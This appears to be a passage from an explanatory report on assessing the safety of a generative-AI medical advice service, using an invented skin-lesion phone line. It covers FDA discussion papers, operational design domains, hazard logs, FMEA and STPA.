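The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits UpDoc to adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription, and excludes people with type 1. The clinician's safety instructions cover only non-emergency high and low blood sugar. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company later add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin and new ways to enter data, including voice commands. The dosing logic must remain deterministic throughout these changes, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

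The clearance is weak evidence about language models, because the FDA's summary does not mention one. The agency compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin product with the same intended use, and relied on software documents and usability studies with patients and clinicians. It listed clinical studies as not applicable. The summary also gives no error rate for speech recognition, although if the software registers "fifty" as "fifteen", a correct calculation could still give the patient a wrong instruction. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

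People disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a medical device that uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market did so. The disagreement may arise because some people count UpDoc's conversation and others count only its dose calculation.

Cognita CXR, which takes in chest X-rays and drafts reports on them, is a closer match to the skin-advice line. It has the FDA's breakthrough device designation, which only offers a company closer contact with the FDA during development and review and isn't permission to sell the device. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports preliminary data showing that it made reading X-rays 18% more efficient, but that doesn't show whether doctors miss more tumours when they use it.

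### What the FDA is considering

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper sets no policy. Its central idea is that a device company must have its finished product evaluated as configured for real use, and "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.

The paper rates each function of a product on two scales. One scale runs from giving general information, through directing someone towards an action, to acting without supervision. The other measures how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. Telling a caller that they don't need to see a doctor about a mole would rank fairly high on both, because it directs the caller to do nothing and the mole could be cancer.

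Innolitics describes several consequences that would matter to the health service. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer would not make it less directive. The FDA may also rate a function for patients as more serious than one for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. A product that sent everyone to hospital would not be safe either, because the FDA would count excessive referrals as harm. Companies still can't use the scales to plan a study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each position would require or how the scales relate to its existing device classes.

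The FDA also suggests a way to assess a device when its builder knows little about the underlying model. The model maker could give the agency a confidential master file, and device companies could refer to it with the maker's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a manufacturer of gel capsules that keeps its recipe from drug companies but shows it to the FDA. The file could include the origin of the training data, failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and promises to give notice of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe.

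The comparison with capsules is helpful, but it favours the model maker. A capsule does much the same job in every drug, whereas a model may book an appointment in one product and assess a mole in another. A confidential file also informs the regulator more than the builder. The health service could refer to a file it had never read, without its own assessors learning anything more about the model's failures. Makers may also choose not to file, since filing would be voluntary. The FDA itself asks what would make the files useful when makers have "limited incentive to disclose" what is in them.

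### Uses that nobody has tested

Two ordinary business documents can leave a use unassessed while everyone appears to have been careful.

A maker can forbid medical diagnosis in its terms of use without ever testing how accurately its model diagnoses. Such a ban is easy to write, and under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a clear ban on high-risk uses can also release the provider of a general-purpose system from having to help whoever later adapts it. A ban reduces risk if the maker enforces it, for example by closing the accounts of companies that break it. Otherwise, people will keep sending the model photographs of moles to diagnose.

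The other is the system card, a developer's published account of how it tested and safeguarded a system. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers both vision and health questions. Good results in both areas would not show a builder that the model can advise on skin problems. A model can be good at answering written medical questions and recognising everyday objects, yet fail when a caller sends a blurred picture of a mole and mentions, halfway through a rambling description, that it has started to bleed. The card may also describe a different version from the one the builder uses, with other filters and settings.

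The builder can close some of this gap before it signs a contract. It should ask the maker:

- Do your terms allow this exact use, and will you confirm that in writing?
- Which of your tests used similar inputs, in the same combination of modalities?
- Which version did you test, and can we stay on it?
- How much notice will you give before you change or withdraw it?
- What failures have other customers in this field reported?

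If the maker forbids the use, the builder needs written permission or another model. If the maker permits it but can't answer the other questions, the builder should treat each missing answer as a risk that nobody has ruled out, and test for it. Piorkowski and colleagues treat missing model documentation as the same kind of risk. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes now, because the maker may change the model without asking them.

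### Whether makers should carry more of the duty

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations often have less money and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

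Testing by the model maker also avoids duplicated work. If a model struggles with photographs of dark skin, fifty health services could each pay to discover the problem, and none of them could retrain the model. The maker could test for it once, correct it and tell everyone. But voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work when a maker gains little from publishing its model's weaknesses.

However, a maker can't assess every use, and won't know about some of them. If the law held it responsible for every product built on its model, it would probably forbid more uses rather than test them, and the health service might lose access to a model that could have found cancers. Builders might also test less if they thought somebody else would pay for their mistakes. Smaller makers and those that release models openly would struggle most with this responsibility, and they have little control over what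 people build.

Under the committee's own principle, who is responsible depends on the hazard. The maker is best able to prevent harm from gaps in the training data, unannounced updates and hidden content rules, while the builder is best able to prevent harm from a confusing phone menu, or from callers hearing "probably harmless" and never calling back. It therefore makes sense to require makers to disclose more and allow more access for testing, and to leave builders to assess each use. The EU has moved in this direction, but its exemption for makers that ban high-risk uses is too broad. A maker that knows its customers are ignoring its ban should at least have to tell them about the failures it has already found.

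Model makers that run their own chat assistants have less excuse for not knowing how their models are used, because they are also the application builders and can study what people ask. A company that has sorted its users' conversations by topic, as OpenAI has, can't reasonably claim not to know that people ask for health advice, even if it tells them in its terms to see a doctor instead.

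## Writing down the operating conditions

The health service has chosen a use, advice on skin lesions, and knows what to ask the model's maker. It must now decide which calls its system should handle, since this use covers both a retired teacher who sends a sharp photograph from a quiet kitchen and a father who shouts over traffic about a rash on his baby. The service records its decision in the system's operational design domain (ODD), the written statement of operating conditions.

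### Operating conditions for cars

In automated driving, an operational design domain (ODD) can cover a vehicle's surroundings, its location, the time of day and the kind of road and traffic. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a system that drives only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The other is a vehicle that stays inside a fixed area and drives only in daylight, at 25 miles per hour or less.

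According to the University of York, once developers have listed the operating conditions, they must show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can reach a safe state by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping at the roadside. If the daylight vehicle is still out at dusk, it has to detect the failing light and then find somewhere to stop. Developers who can't show that a vehicle is safe enough within its conditions may have to narrow them.

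Regulators have adopted the idea too. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the area, road type, road condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The vocabulary isn't settled, even for cars. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) offers standard categories for these descriptions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists such a taxonomy among the UN working group's topics for future work.

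### Khlaaf's five categories

A driving ODD covers conditions such as road types and weather, which don't help describe a chat assistant. Khlaaf keeps the ODD's structure of categories and subcategories but replaces the contents with five categories for AI systems in general.

The application category records the field and the use. Its 17 headings include law and human health. The category lets assessors identify high-stakes uses and connect each risk to a particular use.

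Users and agents are all the people involved with the system, including the end user, the people the model makes judgements about, the people whose data trained it, and the workers who labelled that data. Khlaaf goes into most detail about the "human in the loop", a person whom designers place somewhere in the process, often as a safeguard. Because companies can point to this person without explaining what the person does, Khlaaf lists nine possible roles, taken from work by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. These include correcting the system, providing resilience when it fails, slowing it down and being held accountable. In the skin-advice line, a nurse takes over calls the system can't handle but doesn't check the advice other callers receive. If the ODD mentioned only "a nurse in the loop", a manager could easily assume that the nurse checks all the advice.

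The vector is the route a hazard takes into or through the system. Khlaaf borrows the idea from security, where it refers to the parts an attacker could reach, but also applies it to accidents. A picture of a mole passes through a camera, the phone's image software, an upload page and the model before the caller hears an answer. An error at any of these points could change the advice.

Protected characteristics include age, disability, language, race and 15 others. Khlaaf gives them a separate category because most of the harms identified in deployed AI systems fall disproportionately on protected groups. The last category, assets, covers what the organisation could lose or expose, including its data, money, computing equipment and staff.

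Assessors must consider every category, even where they expect no risk, and they can add others that suit their field. They will later combine the categories to find hazards.

### Which entries a system can check

A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but Khlaaf's categories are harder to check while a system is running, as the skin-advice line shows.

| Category | What the system could check during a call | What people have to think about beforehand |
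|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether the caller is asking about skin | How badly wrong advice could hurt someone |
| Users and agents | The age the caller gives, and whether a nurse is on duty | What the nurse is responsible for, and whose photographs trained the model |
| Vector | Whether the photograph arrived intact, and which model version is running | Where else an error could enter |
| Protected characteristics | The language the caller speaks | Whether some groups get worse advice |
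| Assets | Whether the person opening a stored photograph has permission | What a leak of those photographs would do to callers |

Most of the subcategories are prompts for thinking about harm, and some would make bad operating limits. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents people with darker skin. A developer could make the classifier look safer by limiting its ODD to white patients, but everyone else would lose the service. The assessment should treat race as a reason to test, and the ODD should cover every skin tone.

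*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) puts an inadequately specified operational design domain (ODD) first in its list of 24 AI hazards, because it limits both testing and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. An ODD that contained only "human health, end user, race" would have this problem, because a tester couldn't tell from it whether the system should handle a blurred photograph taken at dusk.

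The taxonomy's published subcategories give assessors little help with measurable limits. Khlaaf could reasonably reply that the taxonomy is a baseline for risk assessment, which assessors should refine to suit their system. It's still clearer to keep two documents, an ODD of conditions that someone can check and a list of Khlaaf's prompts for the hazard search.

### What pictures, speech and long sessions add

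The five categories omit much of what affects a multimodal system. Image quality is the easiest to add, because engineers already measure it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness, contrast and blur as conditions for optical sensors, alongside rain and dust.

The operating conditions can also limit background noise, since software can measure it and ask the caller to move somewhere quieter. Callers can't change their accents, so the provider should test a wide range of them and decide what the system does when speech recognition is uncertain. Even a clear recording can be transcribed incorrectly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases to a transcript,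 which in medical records can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. Reading the important facts back to the caller would catch some of these errors.

The list of languages should contain those the service has tested. A general-purpose model will often reply in other languages too, and a fluent reply can hide poor medical advice.

Pictures of real people require an operating condition because they can reveal more than the system needs. A close-up of a mole on a caller's cheek may identify them, and a photograph taken in a living room may include a child who has nothing to do with the call.

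Session length matters because a long session gives the system more facts to lose track of and more chances to move on to other subjects. If testers have tried only ten-minute calls, they don't know how the system behaves after forty minutes.

Tools are functions that the model can use, such as a web search or an appointment calendar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating each tool as a separate component with an explicit contract and known ways of failing. For an appointment calendar, the contract would cover what the model may send, what it gets back, and what it should do if the calendar doesn't respond.

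Autonomy is how much the system may do without approval. Schnitzer and colleagues rank an inappropriate degree of automation second in their list. A system that suggests appointments and one that cancels them may run on the same model, but only the second can leave a patient without a doctor's appointment before anyone has checked its decision.

Conditions also affect one another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which contains the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how they interact. For example, a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed. Similarly, a dim photograph may be good enough for a large, dark mole but useless for a small one close in colour to the surrounding skin.

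When a system takes several modalities, each input can be acceptable while the combination is not. A caller might send a sharp picture of a mole on their arm and then clearly describe, aloud, a different mole on their back. The picture and the recording would both pass their quality checks, but the advice could be about the wrong mole. The ODD therefore needs a condition that the inputs refer to the same thing.

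### Drawing the boundary from data

Aviation engineers face a related problem, because a machine-learning model can fail in conditions its training data didn't cover. Kaakai and colleagues describe an operational design domain (ODD) by its parameters, the values each can take and, where relevant, how often they occur. They group the parameters into the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of the system, such as whether it must work with a failed sensor.

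Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should work. For take-off, they give an AI component altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds up to Mach 0.4, or four-tenths of the speed of sound. Because they have too little data on take-offs below sea level, they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. Other parts of the component or aircraft have to handle the lower altitudes. The health service could do the same by accepting calls in six languages, letting the model answer in two and passing the other calls to staff.

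An ODD can also turn out to be wrong in service. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the Mach 0.4 limit during take-off, so the engineers must either exclude these aircraft or raise the limit.

Kaakai and colleagues are most concerned about "novelty data", inputs that fall inside the written limits only because the ODD lacks a parameter that would have excluded them. The flight envelope above, for example, leaves out air temperature. Warmer air lowers an aircraft's Mach number for the same true speed, so the model can receive values that look normal and give a response meant for other conditions. Monitoring may not catch this, because designers who knew to measure temperature would already have included it in the ODD.

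The skin-advice line could have the same trouble with phones that automatically smooth skin in photographs. The picture would be bright and sharp enough to pass every check, but the ragged edge of a melanoma might be gone. Someone has to realise that the phone's software matters, because tightening the limits on blur and brightness would not reveal the problem.

Christensen and colleagues try to reduce the reliance on experts. They argue that experts can't easily define an ODD for a complex system, and that the connections between parameters are sometimes almost impossible to write down beforehand. Their method builds the boundary from recorded conditions instead:

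1. Collect samples of conditions that belong in the ODD and, where available, samples that don't.
2. Give each accepted sample a score that is 1 at the sample itself and falls towards 0 with distance. With a single parameter, the score for a new condition *x* near sample *xᵢ* is αᵢ = exp(−½((x − xᵢ)/σᵢ)²), where σᵢ sets how far the sample's influence reaches.
3. Combine the scores as α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N).
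4. Count the new condition as inside the ODD if α is at or above a threshold.
5. If a sample known to be outside scores too high, shrink the reach of the accepted sample that contributes most to its score, and repeat until the score is low enough.

Suppose the service has accepted photographs with brightness 50 and 60 on a scale of 100, each with a reach of 10, and sets the threshold at 0.5 (illustrative figures). A photograph with brightness 70 scores about 0.14 from the sample at 50 and 0.61 from the sample at 60. These combine to 1 − 0.86 × 0.39, or about 0.66, which is above the threshold, so the photograph is inside the operating conditions. A photograph with brightness 90 has a combined score of about 0.01 and is outside them.

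The team tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case. The method can represent boundaries with awkward shapes, which a list of minimum and maximum values can't do. It is less suited to the skin-advice line, because it assumes that every parameter is a continuous number, and "asking about someone else's skin" isn't. People still have to choose which parameters to record, so the method wouldn't account for a phone filter they forgot to include. It could also exclude people unfairly. If skin tone were a parameter and the service had neglected to collect enough accepted samples from dark-skinned callers, the boundary would tend to leave those callers out.

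### Smaller domains for single functions

Another approach is to divide the ODD into smaller ones. Kaakai and colleagues credit Koopman, Osyk and Weast with proposing these "micro-ODDs" in 2019. Each micro-ODD sets useful bounds on the safety-related parameters in its part of the ODD and can be tied to particular tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the idea to choose a car's emergency backup. Forward-looking radar connected to the brakes may work well in traffic, but on a highway it would be better to look further ahead with cameras and adjust the speed. A detector identifies the situation and selects the matching backup. This should lead to fewer false alarms and less abrupt braking than using one backup everywhere.

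For the health service, it makes sense to set separate limits for the photograph, the conversation and the final advice. If the line is noisy, the call can then continue, because the caller can type the answers and the photograph is still usable. Dividing the service by type of lesion would be riskier. Bloomfield and Rushby think detecting a car's situation is probably fairly simple, but telling a harmless mole from one that needs different handling is the main purpose of the skin-advice line. If the detector chose the wrong category, the system would apply the wrong limits to the rest of the call.

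### Conditions that matter to the model

In all of these methods, people first decide what to measure. Ryan and McDermid argued in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that a description of operating conditions based on human understanding can give developers false confidence. People describe a street by its weather, signs and road users, whereas a neural network, a model with many layers of learned calculations, receives arrays of numbers. Fog is difficult for a human driver but may not be for the model, which may fail on something a person would hardly notice. In their example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus.

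Ryan and McDermid would still use a human description to design the system. Developers would then probe the model to find out where it works, compare this with the description, and plan for the gaps. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and no other measure would work better. But Ryan and McDermid don't know whether this is feasible. Someone would have to translate the model's internal numbers into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change those conditions.

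The health service can't look inside another company's model, but it can run simple tests from the outside. It could photograph the same mole on a white towel and a blue one, with and without a ruler, and with three brands of phone. If adding the ruler changes the advice, the ODD should cover rulers, even though a dermatologist might not have thought to list them.

The human description is still useful despite their criticism, because callers and nurses need limits they can understand, such as "photographs without a ruler". But each limit, such as a statement that the system works in ordinary indoor light, is only a proposal until someone has tested it.

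### Whether open-ended input can have limits

The main objection to an ODD for a general-purpose model is that people can say or show it anything. Roads vary widely, but a car on a motorway only has to deal with driving, while a model answering a health line may have to interpret a poem that a caller reads out.

An organisation can limit many things around the input. It can fix the use, restrict who gets access, design an interface that asks for one photograph and a few answers, and leave out tools that the job doesn't require. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that narrowing a system to a specific function makes its hazards easier to anticipate and can remove some of them. In their example, a medical-advice system has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons and should be unable to do so. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) goes further and proposes turning a field's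 rules and conditions into a "domain interface" between the AI system and its surroundings, where designers can use them to guide, restrict and evaluate the system's behaviour.

This reply works well for tools and permissions, because ordinary software can enforce them. A system with no connection to patient records can't open them, whatever the caller says.

It works less well for the meaning of what callers say. Somebody who rings about a mole may mention chest pain, or say that they no longer want to live. The service can add a rule that every unexpected subject goes to a nurse, but the system has to understand the caller to apply it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the check on whether a system is inside its ODD must be accurate enough, and that guards for language models may need machine learning of their own. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for a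 similar reason, since in a safety-by-design setting each detector would need its own ODD.

Some conditions also depend on users being honest. A worried husband may send a picture of his wife's back and say it is his own, because he knows she won't ring. Measuring the photograph is unlikely to reveal this.

Leaving the ODD isn't always safe either. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends that in high-stakes fields a system ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error. But abstaining is a good answer only if the caller can get help elsewhere. A car that stops at the roadside has usually reduced the danger, whereas a caller whom the system turns away may leave a melanoma untreated.

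An operational design domain (ODD) does not work at all for an open chat assistant, because its users decide what it is for. An ODD is well worth writing for a service with a narrow purpose, limited tools and staff who can take over, because it reduces the range of inputs that assessors have to consider, though that range is still infinite.

### The skin-advice line's operating conditions

The invented health service uses its system only to advise adults who are worried about a mole or other lesion. The caller rings the line and receives a text message with a link for uploading photographs. The system, built on a general-purpose model, looks at the photographs and asks the caller to describe the lesion and its history. It then tells the caller that they should see a doctor urgently, should make a routine appointment, or don't need an appointment unless something changes. It doesn't name a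 disease or recommend a treatment. Nurses take over calls that fall outside the operating conditions, but they don't review the system's answers on other calls.

All the limits below are illustrative.

| Condition | Limit | How the service checks it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to see a doctor about one skin lesion | The caller chooses from a menu, and software screens the conversation | A nurse takes over |
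| Emergencies | No heavy bleeding, trouble breathing or similar sign | The system asks at the start and screens for these signs throughout | The caller hears the emergency number and a nurse joins |
| Caller | An adult asking about their own skin | The system asks | A nurse takes over |
| Language | English or Spanish | The caller chooses, and software compares the choice with the speech | A nurse and an interpreter take over |
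| Sound | Speech at least 15 decibels above the background noise | Software measures it, and the system reads key facts back | The caller moves or types; a nurse takes over after two failed attempts |
| Photo quality | One to three photos, with the lesion at least 300 pixels wide and blur and brightness within set limits | Software on the upload page measures them | The caller retakes the photo up to twice, then speaks to a nurse |
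| People in the photo | No bystanders, and no face unless the lesion is on it | Face-detection software on the upload page | The caller crops or retakes the photo |
| Matching inputs | The photo and the description are of the same lesion | The system describes where the lesion appears to be, and the caller confirms | The caller sends another photo or speaks to a nurse |
| Body site | Not the eye, mouth, nails or genitals | The system asks | A nurse arranges an examination |
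| Length | Ten minutes | A timer | A nurse continues the call |
| Tools | Can send the upload link and transfer calls; cannot search the web, open records or book appointments | Software permissions | Software blocks and records the attempt |
| Autonomy | Gives one of the three approved answers | Software compares the answer with the list | The caller hears no answer from the system and a nurse takes over |
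| Model | The version and settings that the service tested | Software compares them at the start of each call | Nurses take all calls |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., with a nurse free | Software checks the rota and the queue | A recorded message gives the out-of-hours number |

The last row is there because most of the others depend on it. If every nurse is busy, the system can detect a bad photograph and still have nobody to pass the caller to.

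The checks differ in strength. The timer and the permissions are ordinary software and easy to test. Emergency screening depends on AI understanding speech, and the age check depends on callers telling the truth. The service should mark the rows for these two checks as weaker, because it will have to decide later how to enforce them during calls.

The service intends to help people with any skin tone or accent, so there is no row for either. The service has to show through testing that the system works for all of these people. If it works badly for some, the service should fix it or have nurses take all the calls until it works for them all.

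Sensible limits can exclude many people when combined. Suppose 90% of callers are adults asking about their own skin, 95% speak one of the two languages, 95% pass the sound check, 85% provide a usable photograph and 97% have a lesion on a permitted part of the body. If these conditions are independent, the share who meet all five is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.97, or about 67%. Of 20,000 callers a year, about 6,600 would need a nurse. At ten minutes each, that is 1,100 hours of work a year, which the service should include in its budget before promising savings.

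The conditions probably aren't independent, and the third of callers who fail them won't be a random sample. Someone with an old phone may have both a poor camera and a poor microphone, and someone with shaky hands may never manage a sharp picture. The service could reduce the number of callers who fail by accepting worse photographs, but its advice might then be wrong more often. It could also let a relative or pharmacist take the picture, which would help some of these callers without lowering the standard.

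## Finding the hazards

A call can meet every operating condition of the skin-advice line and still end badly. Assessors next look for the ways this could happen and record each of these hazards as a row in a table called the hazard log.

### What goes into the log

Khlaaf's template for the log has 13 columns. The first four record each hazard's number, its source (such as the system's design), its description, and a trigger event that can turn it into harm. The next five cover the ODD categories, from application to assets, and the tenth lists the potential effects. Assessors fill in the last three columns later, with the rating, the mitigations and the new rating.

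Khlaaf gives three example entries, shown here with the template's columns as rows.

| Column | Skin-cancer classifier | Self-driving car | Data labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | System design (model training) | System implementation | Human rights |
| Hazard | The training data doesn't properly represent some groups | A "not a number" value reaches the speed limit in the planning software | A worker sees material that promotes hate crimes against people of their gender identity |
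| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on skin that isn't white | An imprecise calculation returns "not a number" | The worker helps to train a model |
| Application | Human health | Automotive and transportation | Marketing, advertising and microtargeting |
| Users and agents | End user | Model user | Human in the loop, for fine-tuning and correction |
| Vector | Training data | Source code | Training data |
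| Protected characteristic | Race | None | Gender identity |
| Assets | Data | Parts of the AI system | Human resources |
| Potential effects | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign | The car accelerates out of control and injures or kills someone | Distress, and possibly long-term mental illness |

The first example shows why the hazard and the trigger have separate columns. The gap in the training data exists as soon as the developer trains the classifier, but it harms nobody until someone uses the classifier on a patient whom the data doesn't represent. The developer can address the hazard by collecting more photographs, or prevent the trigger by withholding the classifier until those photographs have been collected.

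"Not a number" is the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, checking whether a number is greater than this value always gives "false". If the car's speed limit were set to "not a number", software that checks whether the car is exceeding the limit would get the answer "no" at any speed.

The labeller's entry concerns harm to a worker who may never use the product. The harm happens before release, so no test of the finished system would reveal it.

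A programmer might find the second hazard but miss the third, while a lawyer might do the opposite. Khlaaf therefore recommends splitting the work among people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law, who study the system at different levels, from its specifications to its maintenance.

### Two hazards on the skin-advice line

The health service could begin its own log with these two entries.

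| Column | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Design of the service | Design of the service |
| Hazard | A caller has to watch a mole that they can't see | The system combines a photograph of one mole with the history of another |
| Trigger | The system says "no appointment unless something changes" to someone who lives alone and has a mole on their back | A caller with two moles on the same forearm photographs one and describes the other |
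| Application | Human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user | End user |
| Vector | Spoken answer | Photograph and speech together |
| Protected characteristic | Age, disability | Disability, such as poor eyesight |
| Assets | None | None |
| Potential effects | The mole changes, nobody notices, and a cancer spreads | The caller stays at home with a cancer |

Nothing malfunctions in H1. A visitor took a good photograph, the system judged it correctly, and the advice would have been fine for a mole on the hand.

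H2 arises only because the system uses two modalities. Suppose the mole in the photograph is small and even but has doubled in size since spring. The other mole is large and ragged but hasn't changed for ten years. Each mole has one warning sign, so the caller should see a doctor about both. But the system combines the first mole's appearance with the second mole's history, so it assesses a small, even mole that hasn't changed for ten years and tells the caller not to worry.

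The service's existing check on matching inputs wouldn't catch this, because "your left forearm" is right for both moles.

### Why nobody can check every combination

Khlaaf tells assessors to go through all the ODD categories and subcategories and consider every hazard that their interaction could cause. At the lowest level, the published lists contain 17 applications, 16 kinds of user or agent, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. The number of combinations is therefore:

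17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992

Fixing the application, as the health service has done, leaves 36,176 combinations (16 × 17 × 19 × 7). At five minutes each (an illustrative figure), reading them would take one person about 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Many would be meaningless, but someone would have to read them to find out.

Even a team that finished could miss H2. The photograph and the caller's speech both count as "input data" in Khlaaf's list, so H2 would fall under the same combination as a blurred picture. The combination also doesn't describe what might go wrong. The service should replace the general list of vectors with its own, such as the photograph, the speech, the transcript and the spoken answer, and let assessors enter two of them in one cell.

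Hazards are harder still to find in open-ended systems. *ARGOS* (2026), which concerns AI that controls robots, objects to hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that follows open-ended instructions does things that aren't on any list. A list of functions can be fairly complete for the skin-advice line, which has one purpose and two tools, but not for an open chat assistant.

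### Covering every pair instead

Software testers face the same rapid growth in combinations, and they often settle for pairwise coverage. They choose a small set of test cases in which every value of one condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. For example, two kinds of photograph, two levels of noise and two languages make eight combinations, but four test cases are enough to cover every pair of values.

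| Photograph | Sound | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Quiet | English |
| Sharp | Noisy | Spanish |
| Blurred | Quiet | Spanish |
| Blurred | Noisy | English |

Khlaaf's two longest lists, vectors and protected characteristics, give 17 × 19 = 323 pairs. Each row can hold only one of these pairs, so the team needs at least 323 rows. With care, the team can arrange these rows to cover all the other pairs too. At five minutes a row, this takes about 27 hours.

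Pairwise coverage misses hazards that need three or more conditions at once. The four rows above never combine a blurred photograph, a noisy room and a Spanish speaker. Suppose the system makes up for a blurred photograph by asking more questions, and its speech recognition works in noisy rooms for English but not for Spanish. Then only the missing combination would leave the system without a usable picture or a usable description.

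With the application fixed, the full lists for the remaining four categories contain 11,461 possible triples. Each row contains four triples, so 323 rows can cover at most 1,292 of them, or about 11%. Covering every triple would take at least 16 × 17 × 19 = 5,168 rows.

The pairs are therefore useful for catching omissions, such as a team's failure to consider how language affects the spoken answer. They are a poor place to start, because they don't help the assessor work out how harm would come about. FMEA and STPA are better for that.

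### How FMEA works

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, break Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) into six steps:

1. List the functions of the system or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur from 1 to 10.
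5. Work out how someone would detect the failure and score this from 1 to 10, with 10 for failures that are hardest to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a Risk Priority Number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Rismani and colleagues sorted failure modes into types, which help an analyst who has run out of ideas. A function can fail completely, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended. One function of the skin-advice line is to turn the caller's speech into text.

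| Type | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | The software produces no text | The system asks the caller to repeat |
| Partial | "It hasn't stopped bleeding" becomes "it has stopped bleeding" | The system may reassure a caller who needs a doctor |
| Too much | The software adds a sentence that the caller didn't say | The system gives advice based on an invented symptom |
| Unintended | The software transcribes a relative who is talking in the background | The system mixes two people's histories |

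The complete loss is the least dangerous of these because everyone notices it. The lost "not" is much worse. If the service scored it 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection (illustrative figures), its Risk Priority Number would be 9 × 4 × 7 = 252.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control and study how people and machines direct one another. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays, explains that the method can reveal accidents in which every component works correctly. Such accidents can come from bad timing, a wrong assumption built into one part about another, or poor coordination between people and machines.

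Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, explain the method in four stages, which the health service could follow like this:

1. Name the losses that matter to the people involved, and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a death from untreated cancer. The hazard behind it is that a caller with a dangerous lesion believes they don't need a doctor. Analysts turn each hazard around to get a constraint, such as "callers with a dangerous lesion must not leave the call believing that they don't need a doctor".
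2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions, who receives them and what information comes back. The service's clinical lead sets the rules, the system advises callers and transfers some to nurses, and the nurses report to the clinical lead.
3. Go through every instruction, or control action, and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

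The second stage can reveal a problem as soon as the drawing is finished. Nurses tell the clinical lead about the calls they take over, but nobody reports on the callers whom a wrong answer could kill, those who were told they didn't need an appointment, so the clinical lead could watch the service for a year and see no sign of trouble.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. Applying them to the system's transfer of a call to a nurse gives these entries.

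| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't take it | The caller mentions chest pain, and the system keeps asking about the mole |
| The system takes it when it shouldn't | The caller needs an ambulance but ends up waiting for a nurse |
| The timing or order is wrong | The caller hears "no appointment", hangs up, and misses the transfer |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The phone system drops the caller after five minutes in the queue |

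The fourth stage might explain the wrong order. The emergency screening takes three seconds to process what the caller said, and the system takes two seconds to begin its answer. Each could meet its specification, so an engineer who checked them separately would find no fault.

### A trial on text-to-image models

Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models to see whether safety engineering could find social and ethical harms. To learn how people build and use these models, they first held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released such models.

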